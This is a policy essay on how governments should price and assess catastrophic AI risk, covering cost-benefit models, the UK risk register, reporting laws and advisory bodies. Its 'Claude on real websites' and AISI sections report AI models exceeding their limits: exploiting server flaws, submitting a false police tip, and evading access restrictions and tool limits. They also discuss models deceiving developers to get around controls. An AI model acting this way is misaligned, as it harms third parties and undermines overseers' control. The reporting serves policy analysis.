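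If the three risks are independent, they combine to about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe of the minimum size would kill about five-ninths of the world's population. After allowing for people who will die of other causes first, Shulman and Thornley estimate that each American has about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

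With about 340 million Americans and each life valued at $10 million, cutting that 1% risk by a tenth would be worth roughly $3.4 trillion. The argument leaves a wide margin for error, because the same proportional cut would still be worth $340 billion if Ord's estimates were ten times too high.

The margin is necessary because the estimates are weak. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the "most speculative". Ord got his 10% by multiplying two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. The assumption that risk is constant may be wrong in either direction. Shulman and Thornley mention that the most dangerous period might be more than a decade away, but AI has improved so fast since Ord wrote that the danger could come sooner.

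Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" that a government which consistently followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming importance. If they are right, the case for an office for future generations is much weaker, and an AI minister needs such an office less than she needs a finance ministry that applies its own cost-benefit guidance to catastrophes.

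An office would still have tasks such as promoting what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. A refuge for 1,000 people would save few of the 69 million in the British example, so it would almost certainly fail the ordinary test. An office could make the case for it to the public, and governments could then spend as much on it as people were willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

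An office could also ask for the undiscounted figures. Freeman and Groom recommend that projects affecting several generations report their undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. The office could start that discussion, since ordinary departments have no reason to.

How much future lives should count is harder to settle. In New Zealand, *Existential Risks* calculates that extinction threatens many living people and many more future ones, and proposes asking the public how to value the future lives. Asking the public would suit an office better than announcing its own answer. Members of the Knesset objected to a commissioner who told them what was morally right, and that objection would hardly apply to one who reported what voters thought.

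Longtermists can reply that people may have other reasons to care about extinction, such as a duty not to destroy what earlier generations built. Those reasons do not necessarily require unlimited sacrifice, but unlike the cost-benefit test, they give a finance ministry no clear point at which to stop spending.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

The examples so far treat a precaution as a one-time expense. Slowing AI could also mean giving up years of unusually fast growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who studied six future-generations offices) examined that tradeoff in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

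In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI. After shutting it off, people keep the wealth they have gained and face no further risk. Jones assumes that Americans now value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption.

One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of death. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so society continues. But as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, while life becomes more valuable to them. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

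How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which the Treasury calls μ. It measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When μ is 1, doubling somebody's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they are. When μ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table includes 1.25, which Freeman and Groom recommend, and 1.5, the top of their plausible range. Its results follow from Jones's formula.

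| Curvature | Years of running AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 times | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A government could therefore use the model to defend accepting a 33% chance of extinction or only a 2% chance, depending on the value it chose for a parameter that few ministers have heard of. Across the values that the Treasury's reviewers consider plausible, the acceptable chance of extinction ranges from 33% to 8%.

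When the curvature is above 1, there is also a limit to how much wealth can benefit people. At a curvature of 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. There is no such limit at a curvature of 1, so enough wealth would justify almost any extinction risk.

These results should not reassure a minister who wants to move fast. The model assumes that AI delivers growth of 10% a year, far more than rich countries are used to. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should stop once a year of life was worth five times consumption. It is already worth six times consumption, so under the model, society should not start at all, whatever the curvature.

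Society in the model also has only two choices, to run AI or to stop for good. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of the paper written for non-economists, lets society pause to work on safety and lets the economy grow from other sources. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risk, since a country that stops using advanced AI can still become richer. But Jones found that if AI would also greatly lengthen lives, people should accept a much higher risk, because they stand to gain years of life as well as money.

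Most cabinet decisions involve much smaller gains, and for these the curvature of utility (how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer) hardly matters. A policy that permanently raised consumption by 0.1% would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most about 1 in 6,000, because life is worth six times consumption. A minister could use that as a rough ceiling without taking a position on the curvature.

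### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk with Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile.

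The comparison is useful but imperfect. People were already dying when governments closed shops and schools, and much of the lost output came from people who chose to stay at home. It shows what a country did when its people were frightened, and that may have been too much or too little.

His main calculation is closer to the British example. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of output every year.

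Whether the spending is worthwhile then depends on how much it reduces the risk. Spending 1% of output for 20 years would cost each American about $18,000, assuming output of $90,000 a person. That would be worth the cost if it lowered each person's risk of death by 0.18 percentage points. If nobody knew how to spend the money usefully, even a much larger risk would not justify it.

Charles Jones built a model to test this reasoning under different assumptions. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of output each year to reduce the risk was justified even if future generations were given no weight. For Britain that would be about £30 billion a year, while the AI security programmes in the October 2026 package come to £415 million. The British government could therefore be underspending even if the model's estimate is many times too high.

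But a larger budget might not reduce the risk in proportion. The first £100 million can pay for the best testers, while a thousandth tester may find little that the others missed. Jones also treats misuse as one of two main kinds of existential risk. His 2025 slides give the example of someone using AI to design an extremely lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms. A government can buy vaccines and air filters against such a virus, but it is much less clear what would stop a system that had escaped human control.

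### Probabilities that nobody can verify

Critics can fairly say that all these calculations give false precision to guesses. Experts disagree so widely that a department could choose a low probability to justify approving a data centre, or a high one to justify a bigger safety budget.

A break-even figure reduces the need for an exact estimate of the risk. Officials can instead ask whether a £3 billion precaution would lower the risk by more than 1 in 46,000. Anyone who thinks the total risk is smaller than that should reject the precaution, while someone who puts it at 1% should support the precaution if it removes even a four-hundredth of the risk. A government that rejects the precaution without doing this calculation is still acting as if the reduction would be less than 1 in 46,000.

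Experts who agree on the total risk could still disagree about how much a precaution would reduce it. One might think a new testing laboratory would remove a tenth of the risk, and another a ten-thousandth. A precaution could also increase the danger, for example by delaying a careful developer while a careless one catches up. If officials wrongly assume that a precaution reduces the risk, changing the value they place on each life won't correct the calculation. They can only explain how they expect the precaution to work and test whether their conclusion holds under less favourable assumptions.

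### Losses without a limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem in 2009 while writing about climate change. The expected loss is usually finite because very large losses are very rare, but Weitzman showed that it can be infinite when people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing £100 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £10 trillion, and so on. Each step adds £1 billion to the expected loss, so if the steps never end, the total grows without limit.

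Weitzman's "dismal theorem" assumes that the probability of extreme losses shrinks slowly as the losses grow (a "fat tail") and that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little consumption in the worst future. This doesn't help a finance minister decide how much to spend, particularly when the same reasoning could justify spending the whole budget on AI, pandemics or asteroids.

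William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that these conditions are special and need not hold in reality. The British example avoids the problem by limiting the possible loss to 69 million lives, valued at £2 million each. Weitzman recognised that a limit would make the answer finite, but the answer would then depend heavily on the limit chosen. Counting future people raises the limit, perhaps without end, and leads back to the extreme sacrifices that Shulman and Thornley want to avoid.

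Weitzman's result remains a good reason to look beyond the most likely outcome. An appraisal that considers only a central forecast, in which AI brings moderate growth and a few accidents, could leave out most of the expected loss.

### People who die while waiting

A precaution that delays useful AI can also lead to deaths. About 650,000 people die in Britain each year. If AI would prevent 1% of those deaths through earlier diagnosis, each year of delay would mean 6,500 more deaths. The precaution in the example saves 6,900 lives in expectation, so a version that delayed medical AI by a year would barely be worth it even if it cost nothing. Ministers who value life above money would still have to make this comparison, because people could die with or without the precaution.

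The strength of the objection depends on what the government delays. A system that reads X-rays doesn't need the ability to design a virus or copy itself to other computers. A rule aimed at dangerous abilities could therefore leave most medical tools alone, whereas a pause on all data centres would affect medical tools as well as dangerous systems. However, developing some future treatments may require the most capable models, so even a narrow rule could delay those treatments.

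Delaying AI by a year would mean losing the lives it would have saved that year, but later patients would still benefit, whereas extinction would end those benefits too. But the patients are much more certain to exist than the catastrophe is to happen, and an official should be as skeptical of speculative disasters as of speculative cures.

### Limits instead of sums

Safety regulators often work differently. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three bands, an approach it first applied to nuclear power. For members of the public, it normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable, whatever the benefits, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further steps would cost grossly more than they are worth.

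Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 1% per decade comes to about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the public limit. The risk from AI alone is roughly 1 in 1,700 a year, still about six times the limit. On these figures, a regulator would require developers to reduce the risk or stop, however much growth AI brings.

Limits also have a political advantage, because ministers can set them before any particular company asks for approval. The developer then has to show that its product meets them. In the middle band, the test favours safety, because a company can refuse a precaution only if it costs far more than its benefit is worth.

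But a regulator still has to estimate the probability of catastrophe to apply a limit. If the true risk were a hundredth of the estimate, it would fall into the middle band, where the regulator would again have to compare costs with benefits. The same limit would also apply regardless of what people gain from a system, although most people would accept more risk from one that cures cancer than from one that writes advertisements.

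A limit for individuals also works poorly for disasters that kill everyone at once. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is barely tolerable for a person living near a factory. Applied to a whole country, it would allow a 1% chance per century of losing the entire population. The Health and Safety Executive uses a separate guideline for large accidents, under which a single event that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than about once in 5,000 years. A limit for AI catastrophe would have to be much stricter, and a parliament could not calculate exactly where to set it.

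Ministers could combine the two methods by setting a limit on the worst risks and applying the cost-benefit test to everything below it. The Green Book allows this. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes value for money in the new edition as a balanced judgement that includes uncertainty and effects without a price, so the decision does not rest on a single figure. That discretion can help a minister who takes catastrophe seriously, but it also lets another disregard a worrying result.

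### What a growth target hides

Suppose an AI minister whose government judges her by yearly growth adopts the £3 billion precaution. Companies complain, some investment goes abroad and output is perhaps 0.1% lower, a loss that statisticians record within months. The precaution also lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, but this benefit doesn't appear in any statistics. If the catastrophe would not have happened even without the precaution, the only visible difference is that the country is £3 billion poorer.

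A precaution that works can look foolish afterward. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, and when the date passed with few failures, many people concluded that the Millennium Bug had been a false alarm. It is still unclear how much of the repair work was necessary.

Her term of office makes this worse. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the chance of a global catastrophe in any two years is less than 0.4%. A minister who cancels the precaution and leaves after two years therefore has a better than 99% chance of claiming the extra growth without answering for a disaster. She could make that choice without being careless or corrupt, just by pursuing what her government measures.

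If the same yearly accounts included the risk, at £2 million per life, a 1% risk of death per decade would have an expected cost to the British population of about £138 billion a year. That is 4.6% of national output, roughly three times what the economy gains in a year of 1.5% growth. A risk a hundred times smaller would cost £1.4 billion a year, which would get little attention in the Treasury. The minister's decision therefore depends mostly on which probability her officials give her.

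## How AI risk gets assessed and reaches ministers

British ministers get their figures on national dangers largely from the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document in which officials score possible emergencies by likelihood and impact. The government published the latest edition of the public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. AI makes several of the emergencies in the register more likely, but the government treats AI itself as a gradual problem and analyses it in a separate document, without giving it a probability.

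### From a first worry to a cabinet committee

Suppose an official worries that AI agents could shut down hospital computers across the country. In a progress report on its resilience plan, the UK government (2026) described most of the steps that would follow.

1. Officials consult departments, the devolved governments, scientists and outside experts about which risks to include.
2. A "lead government department" takes ownership of each risk. The energy department, for example, owns the risk of a national power cut.
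3. With help from experts, the department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario".
4. The department scores the scenario for likelihood and impact, and a panel of experts with an independent chair reviews the result.
5. Departments plan for the scenario. For catastrophic risks, the Cabinet Office and the lead department chair a joint board. According to a UK government update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, these boards can take a problem to the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers.

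The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In the scenario for a new pandemic, half the population falls ill.

Likelihood is scored from 1 to 5: 1 (below 0.2%), 2 (0.2–1%), 3 (1–5%), 4 (5–25%) and 5 (above 25%). The scores cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. Impact is scored from 1 to 5 based on the worst effects in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. A new pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

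These scales are coarse at the extremes. A risk of 1 in 600 gets the same likelihood score as a risk of 1 in 6 million. In the 2023 edition, the top score for deaths began at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would have scored the same as one that killed 690,000. That may be good enough for emergency planning, but multiplying such scores does not give an expected loss.

### AI as a "chronic" risk

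The guide separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, from chronic risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Its examples of chronic risks are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence". The register's 95 entries cover acute risks.

AI affects these entries indirectly, because a department updating one must show how AI and other chronic risks could make that emergency worse. The trade publication Defence Online (2026) reports seven new risks in the July edition, including cyberattacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems. The entries cover much of the danger from AI misuse, since hospitals need similar backup plans whether or not an attacker used AI.

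Loss of control is harder to fit in because it is not just a worse version of a familiar emergency. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include it. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise that it would, but said the technology department's own AI risk register already included loss-of-control scenarios. So some officials are tracking the risk, but the guide published five months later does not mention it.

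The main public account of AI risk is in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 risks. It uses workshops and scenarios instead of probabilities, on the grounds that probabilities work less well for systemic, lasting problems. The AI entry covers bias, fraud, disinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and a diagram adds that advanced AI might help somebody design a biological weapon. The analysis mentions that AI could outpace safety measures but does not discuss loss of control. The government plans a new edition before the end of this parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

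Job losses from AI would build up over years, so it makes sense to call them a chronic risk. The label fits less well for an AI system that escapes its operators and disables hospitals in an afternoon. A government can cover climate change in a document on chronic risks and floods in one on acute risks, and it could divide AI risks the same way.

### Where a new risk drops out

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of that edition and promised a separate process for them. That process took about two years to produce its first public analysis.

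The time horizon is part of the problem. If loss of control is unlikely before 2032 but fairly likely by 2040, a five-year assessment will give it a low score, even though some precautions might take ten years to prepare. In response to the 2023 register, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked for an assessment of chronic risks, including extreme ones, over 15 to 25 years. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* does look up to 20 years ahead, but it gives no probabilities, so these documents can give ministers numbers only for the next few years.

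A lack of past events also makes it easier to dismiss a risk as a "highly unlikely extreme". British officials had many past pandemics to learn from, but before Covid-19 they still prepared for the wrong kind, basing their worst case on influenza. They have since widened their planning to all five routes by which diseases spread. For AI, they have no past catastrophe to help them choose a scenario. Research can fill part of this gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, maps six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, step by step from the first hazard to the final harm.

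Departmental responsibility is less clear for AI risks than for power cuts. An AI-designed virus would concern the health, interior, defence and technology departments, and each could reasonably expect another to lead. In February, loss of control over AI was in the technology department's risk register, which put it with the officials responsible for attracting data centres. The AI portfolio has since been moving between departments, so it is uncertain who keeps that register now.

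### The chief risk officer Britain did not appoint

In 2021 two groups proposed making one senior official responsible for gaps like these. *Future Proof*, a report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommended a government chief risk officer and a system of "three lines of defence", which many banks use. Departments would manage their own risks, the chief risk officer's team would check their work and look for risks that nobody was managing, and independent auditors would check both.

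That December, a House of Lords committee under Lord Arbuthnot published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It too called for a chief risk officer, who would head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The committee found the government's system too secretive and criticised the two-year horizon that officials then used for every risk.

The government's March 2022 reply to the Lords committee is the closest thing to an official response to both the committee and the think tank, since governments are expected to answer parliamentary committees but not think tanks. Ministers largely deferred the matter to a later resilience strategy. In that strategy, published in December 2022, they created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office instead of a chief risk officer.

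The government has adopted several of the smaller ideas. It extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, and a minister now makes an annual resilience statement to parliament. In 2026 a dedicated team, supported by the Government Office for Science, challenged departments' claims about how well prepared they were. Officials are reviewing the scoring method and may use several scenarios for each risk from 2027, as the Covid-19 inquiry recommended in 2024. The government has also appointed "chief resilience officers", but they work for local emergency partnerships and have no authority over departments.

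The argument for the existing system is that the lead department has the experts, contacts and legal powers. A Cabinet Office official would know less about power stations than the energy department does. This argument is weaker for AI, because the department with the expertise may also have an investment target. A chief risk officer could make someone responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, and could challenge a risk score that looked too low. But a prime minister who disliked the challenge could leave the post vacant, as Trump did with the pandemic office.

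### America's 30-year assessment

The US Congress required the homeland security secretary and the head of the emergency agency FEMA to assess catastrophic and existential risks over a much longer period, the next 30 years. The requirement is in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the defence bill of December 2022. The Act covers intentional and accidental threats from emerging technologies, and requires separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences where these are feasible and credible.

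The research organisation RAND published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. Henry Willis and colleagues examined asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. In the AI chapter, they described AI mainly as something that could worsen other dangers, by destabilising governments, economies and infrastructure or by adding to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They also considered whether people might gradually lose power to AI systems. They emphasised the uncertainty about AI, for which they had no record comparable to the traces of past eruptions that geologists use to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt.

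The Act also required a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it. Neither seems to be public. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to produce a national risk register within 240 days. It was supposed to quantify threats to infrastructure and help set budget priorities, which would have made it more useful to a finance ministry than the British scores. The administration does not appear to have published it either.

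US intelligence agencies made AI a major theme of their annual threat assessment, with attention to its use in combat and to economic competition, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In May, two nonprofits, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, published *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a guide for policymakers that covers cyberattacks and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons.

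The American law fixes Britain's short horizon, but its timing is a worse problem. It requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is due in about 2033. RAND finished the last one before AI agents could do a day's programming on their own.

### What developers have to report

No official process can assess an AI model's ability if only a company knows about it. Governments learn what models can do by running their own tests, reading what companies publish, and receiving private briefings. A few laws also require companies to report.

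California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must tell the relevant authority within 24 hours. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control or by stolen models, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

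The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but it takes effect only in January 2027.

These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. The discovery of a dangerous new ability during a test would usually fall outside them.

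*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that, at the federal level, developers have made only the voluntary commitments in the September accord, which six companies signed. In December the companies accepted deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that, besides hiring outside auditors, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the commitments with a deadline involves showing their findings to the government.

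### The cryptography warning

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which should also withstand quantum computers. They are withholding their methods.

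The companies did not mention any legal duty to report the weaknesses, and no law appears to have required it. Nobody had been hurt and no model had escaped control. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, referred instead to the companies' promise in the White House accord to act responsibly. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this because the companies are keeping the exact discovery dates secret.

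The warning did reach the people who needed it. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for a faster move to the new standards, and both companies brought forward their switch to the first half of 2027. The public message was more confused, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the agency urged immediate action on the same day that it and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

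Other governments depended on Washington for the warning. According to *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, US officials briefed Britain's cyber agency, which then confirmed that the discovery was genuine. If the two countries had been in a dispute, or if the US government had wanted to use the weaknesses for spying before anyone fixed them, a British minister might have heard later or not at all.

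The companies also decide which findings to keep secret. In July Anthropic had found better attacks on two other cryptographic methods, which it published in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because they did not affect any system in use. Both decisions seem sensible, but in each case the company first had to judge how serious its own discovery was.

### Claude on real websites

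The second case involved smaller harms and a less timely warning. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, the company described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
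- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged that the effects were minimal.

It did not name the organisations, but one became public. *Fortune* reported that a Claude model had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

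Based on the published facts, none of these actions clearly met the legal definitions. The link-shortening comes closest to California's rule on evading controls, but Anthropic did not describe it as deception or as a sign of catastrophic risk. The disclosure and its publication were therefore probably voluntary.

A developer that is willing to report incidents can report only those it notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An outside review led to the discovery of the fourth case, which supports the argument for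 auditors.

A government that tests AI models itself can find problems without waiting for the company to report them. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, its normal practice at the time. The institute learned something important about the model, but its own test had caused the incident, and it no longer allows such access in its cyber tests.

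### Turning evidence into a probability

Ministers need to know how likely a catastrophe is, and the simplest way to estimate this is to ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual. For some areas, including weapons and cyberattacks, their estimates stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards.

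The definition of catastrophe behind those alarming figures covered either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a financial crash could qualify without killing anyone. The survey's format may also have raised the numbers. MIT FutureTech, which published results from what appears to be the same survey, explains that experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People who are unsure tend to spread points across the available options, and an even spread would give catastrophe 20%.

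Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on this by having people explain their estimates and respond to each other. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The typical superforecaster gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and the typical AI expert gave 12%, a gap that months of discussion barely narrowed.

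Forecasters who have done well on elections and wars may not do as well on AI. The superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Scoring forecasts is also little help with rare disasters, because if nothing happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% and one who said 1% will get almost the same score.

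The table converts these estimates, and Ord's, to the British register's five-year scale. It assumes that the long-term risks are constant over time.

| Estimate | What counts as a disaster | Chance in five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.1% | 1 |
| Ord | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.5% | 2 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 2 |
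| Expert survey (2026) | A million deaths or a $100 billion loss | At least 10% in 18 of 24 areas | 4 or 5 |

The scores range from the bottom of the register's scale to the level of a new pandemic or higher, partly because the definitions differ. But all the scores fit on the scale, so a low probability alone is not a reason to leave AI out of the register.

Model evaluations give firmer evidence on a narrower question. The British institute's result of 9 runs out of 43 is a rate of 21%, but it applies to one model on one task with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so it does not directly give the chance of a national disaster. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, the true rate of bad behaviour could still have been as high as 7%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. These figures hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary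 use, which is increasingly doubtful.

Officials could combine these methods by breaking a disaster into steps and estimating how likely each step is. Evaluations could show whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and experts could judge whether anyone would notice in time. But small differences in these estimates would change the result considerably. With five steps at 50% each, the chance of disaster is 3%, but at 70% each it is 17%. The overall estimate would also be too low if the disaster could happen in a way nobody had thought of.

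A government can also plan for AI without assigning probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is meant to help policymakers prepare for several possible futures. Its five scenarios range from slow progress with little disruption to a rapid take-off that brings strong growth, mass job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A minister could check whether her plan for data centres would still make sense in each scenario. But without probabilities, she could also prepare for the one that suits her growth target and treat the rest as unlikely.

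## Making a cabinet answer a risk warning

A minister can receive a good estimate of a risk and still ignore it. One remedy is "comply or explain", a duty either to follow advice or to give public reasons for not following it. The minister can still reject the advice, but she cannot claim that nobody warned her. The Welsh commissioner's reviews carry such a duty, although few people have measured whether it changes decisions. Better evidence comes from budgets and climate policy, where independent bodies give governments numbers that researchers can check.

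### Fiscal councils and optimistic forecasts

A fiscal council is an independent body that checks a government's budget plans. Finance ministers have a reason to forecast high tax revenue, because a high forecast lets them promise more spending without admitting to a larger deficit. An AI minister has a similar reason to prefer a low estimate of danger. Suppose a finance minister expects the economy to grow by 3% and the council expects 1.5%. Under a "comply or explain" rule, she must either base the budget on the lower figure or publish her reasons for keeping the higher one.

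*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) compares official forecasts with outcomes in 27 EU countries, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. Where a council existed, forecasts of the budget balance before interest payments were more accurate by about one percentage point of GDP, a large improvement when the average error was about one and a half points. But the result was only weakly significant, and the evidence that councils made these forecasts less optimistic was weaker still. Councils had no clear effect on growth forecasts.

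Banks and international organisations publish their own growth forecasts, so a finance minister who strays far from them looks foolish. Governments know much more than anyone else about their own budgets, and Beetsma and colleagues suggest that a council makes more difference to budget forecasts because it challenges that monopoly on information. AI developers have a similar monopoly on information about what their unreleased models can do, so an AI adviser's access to information may matter as much as the minister's duty to reply.

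Countries with stricter budget rules also had more optimistic budget forecasts, perhaps because governments adjusted their figures to appear to obey the rules. A fixed limit on AI risk would similarly tempt governments to report a number just below it.

None of this isolates the effect of comply or explain, and Beetsma and colleagues call experience with it mixed. They also tried to find out whether features such as legal independence or a protected budget made councils more effective, but they could not tell from the data. Countries that create councils may be the ones that already wanted honest budgets.

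The EU has nonetheless extended comply or explain to fiscal councils' assessments through a 2024 directive, according to Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*. The councils' network, EU IFIs, reports that 11 councils were satisfied with their country's progress in adopting the directive, 12 saw too little progress and two saw none. The European Fiscal Board's *Transposition of the revised national budgetary frameworks directive* (2026) warns that gaps in access to information could weaken the councils' scrutiny.

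### The climate committee that ministers have to answer

Britain's Climate Change Committee is a closer model for an AI adviser because it warns about technical risks that stretch decades ahead. It recommends emissions limits for five-year periods, and parliament votes on them. It reports on progress every year, and the government must respond. In 2018 it had eight members, about 30 staff and a budget of £3.7 million a year.

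*The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) found that parliament had followed the committee's advice on targets fully in three of five decisions and partly in the other two. In 2016, for example, it accepted a 57% cut in emissions by 2030 but left out international shipping. The committee had less success with its advice on policy. Ministers largely ignored repeated warnings about farm emissions and overheating buildings, and they often met their duty to respond by promising only to "explore" or "consult on" a proposal.

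So the committee did best when it gave parliament a number to vote on. However, ministers can set a target for 2030 without spending much money or losing many votes now, while replacing people's boilers is immediately expensive and unpopular. Whether the committee's advice was followed may therefore have depended more on these consequences than on the form of the advice. Requiring a cabinet to answer an AI warning with figures and a decision would make the warning harder to evade, but it would not make an expensive safeguard popular.

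The committee's effect on debate is clearer. The share of parliamentary speeches on climate change that mentioned it rose from about 7% in 2010 to 13% in 2017. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) concluded that politicians mainly used the committee as a source of trusted information, and found little sign that it merely justified decisions ministers had already made. But mentions only measure attention, and Fankhauser used to be a member of the committee. The committee's independence probably helped it earn that trust. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* contrasts the committee with Japanese advisory bodies that were close to government and lobbyists and failed to win the public's confidence.

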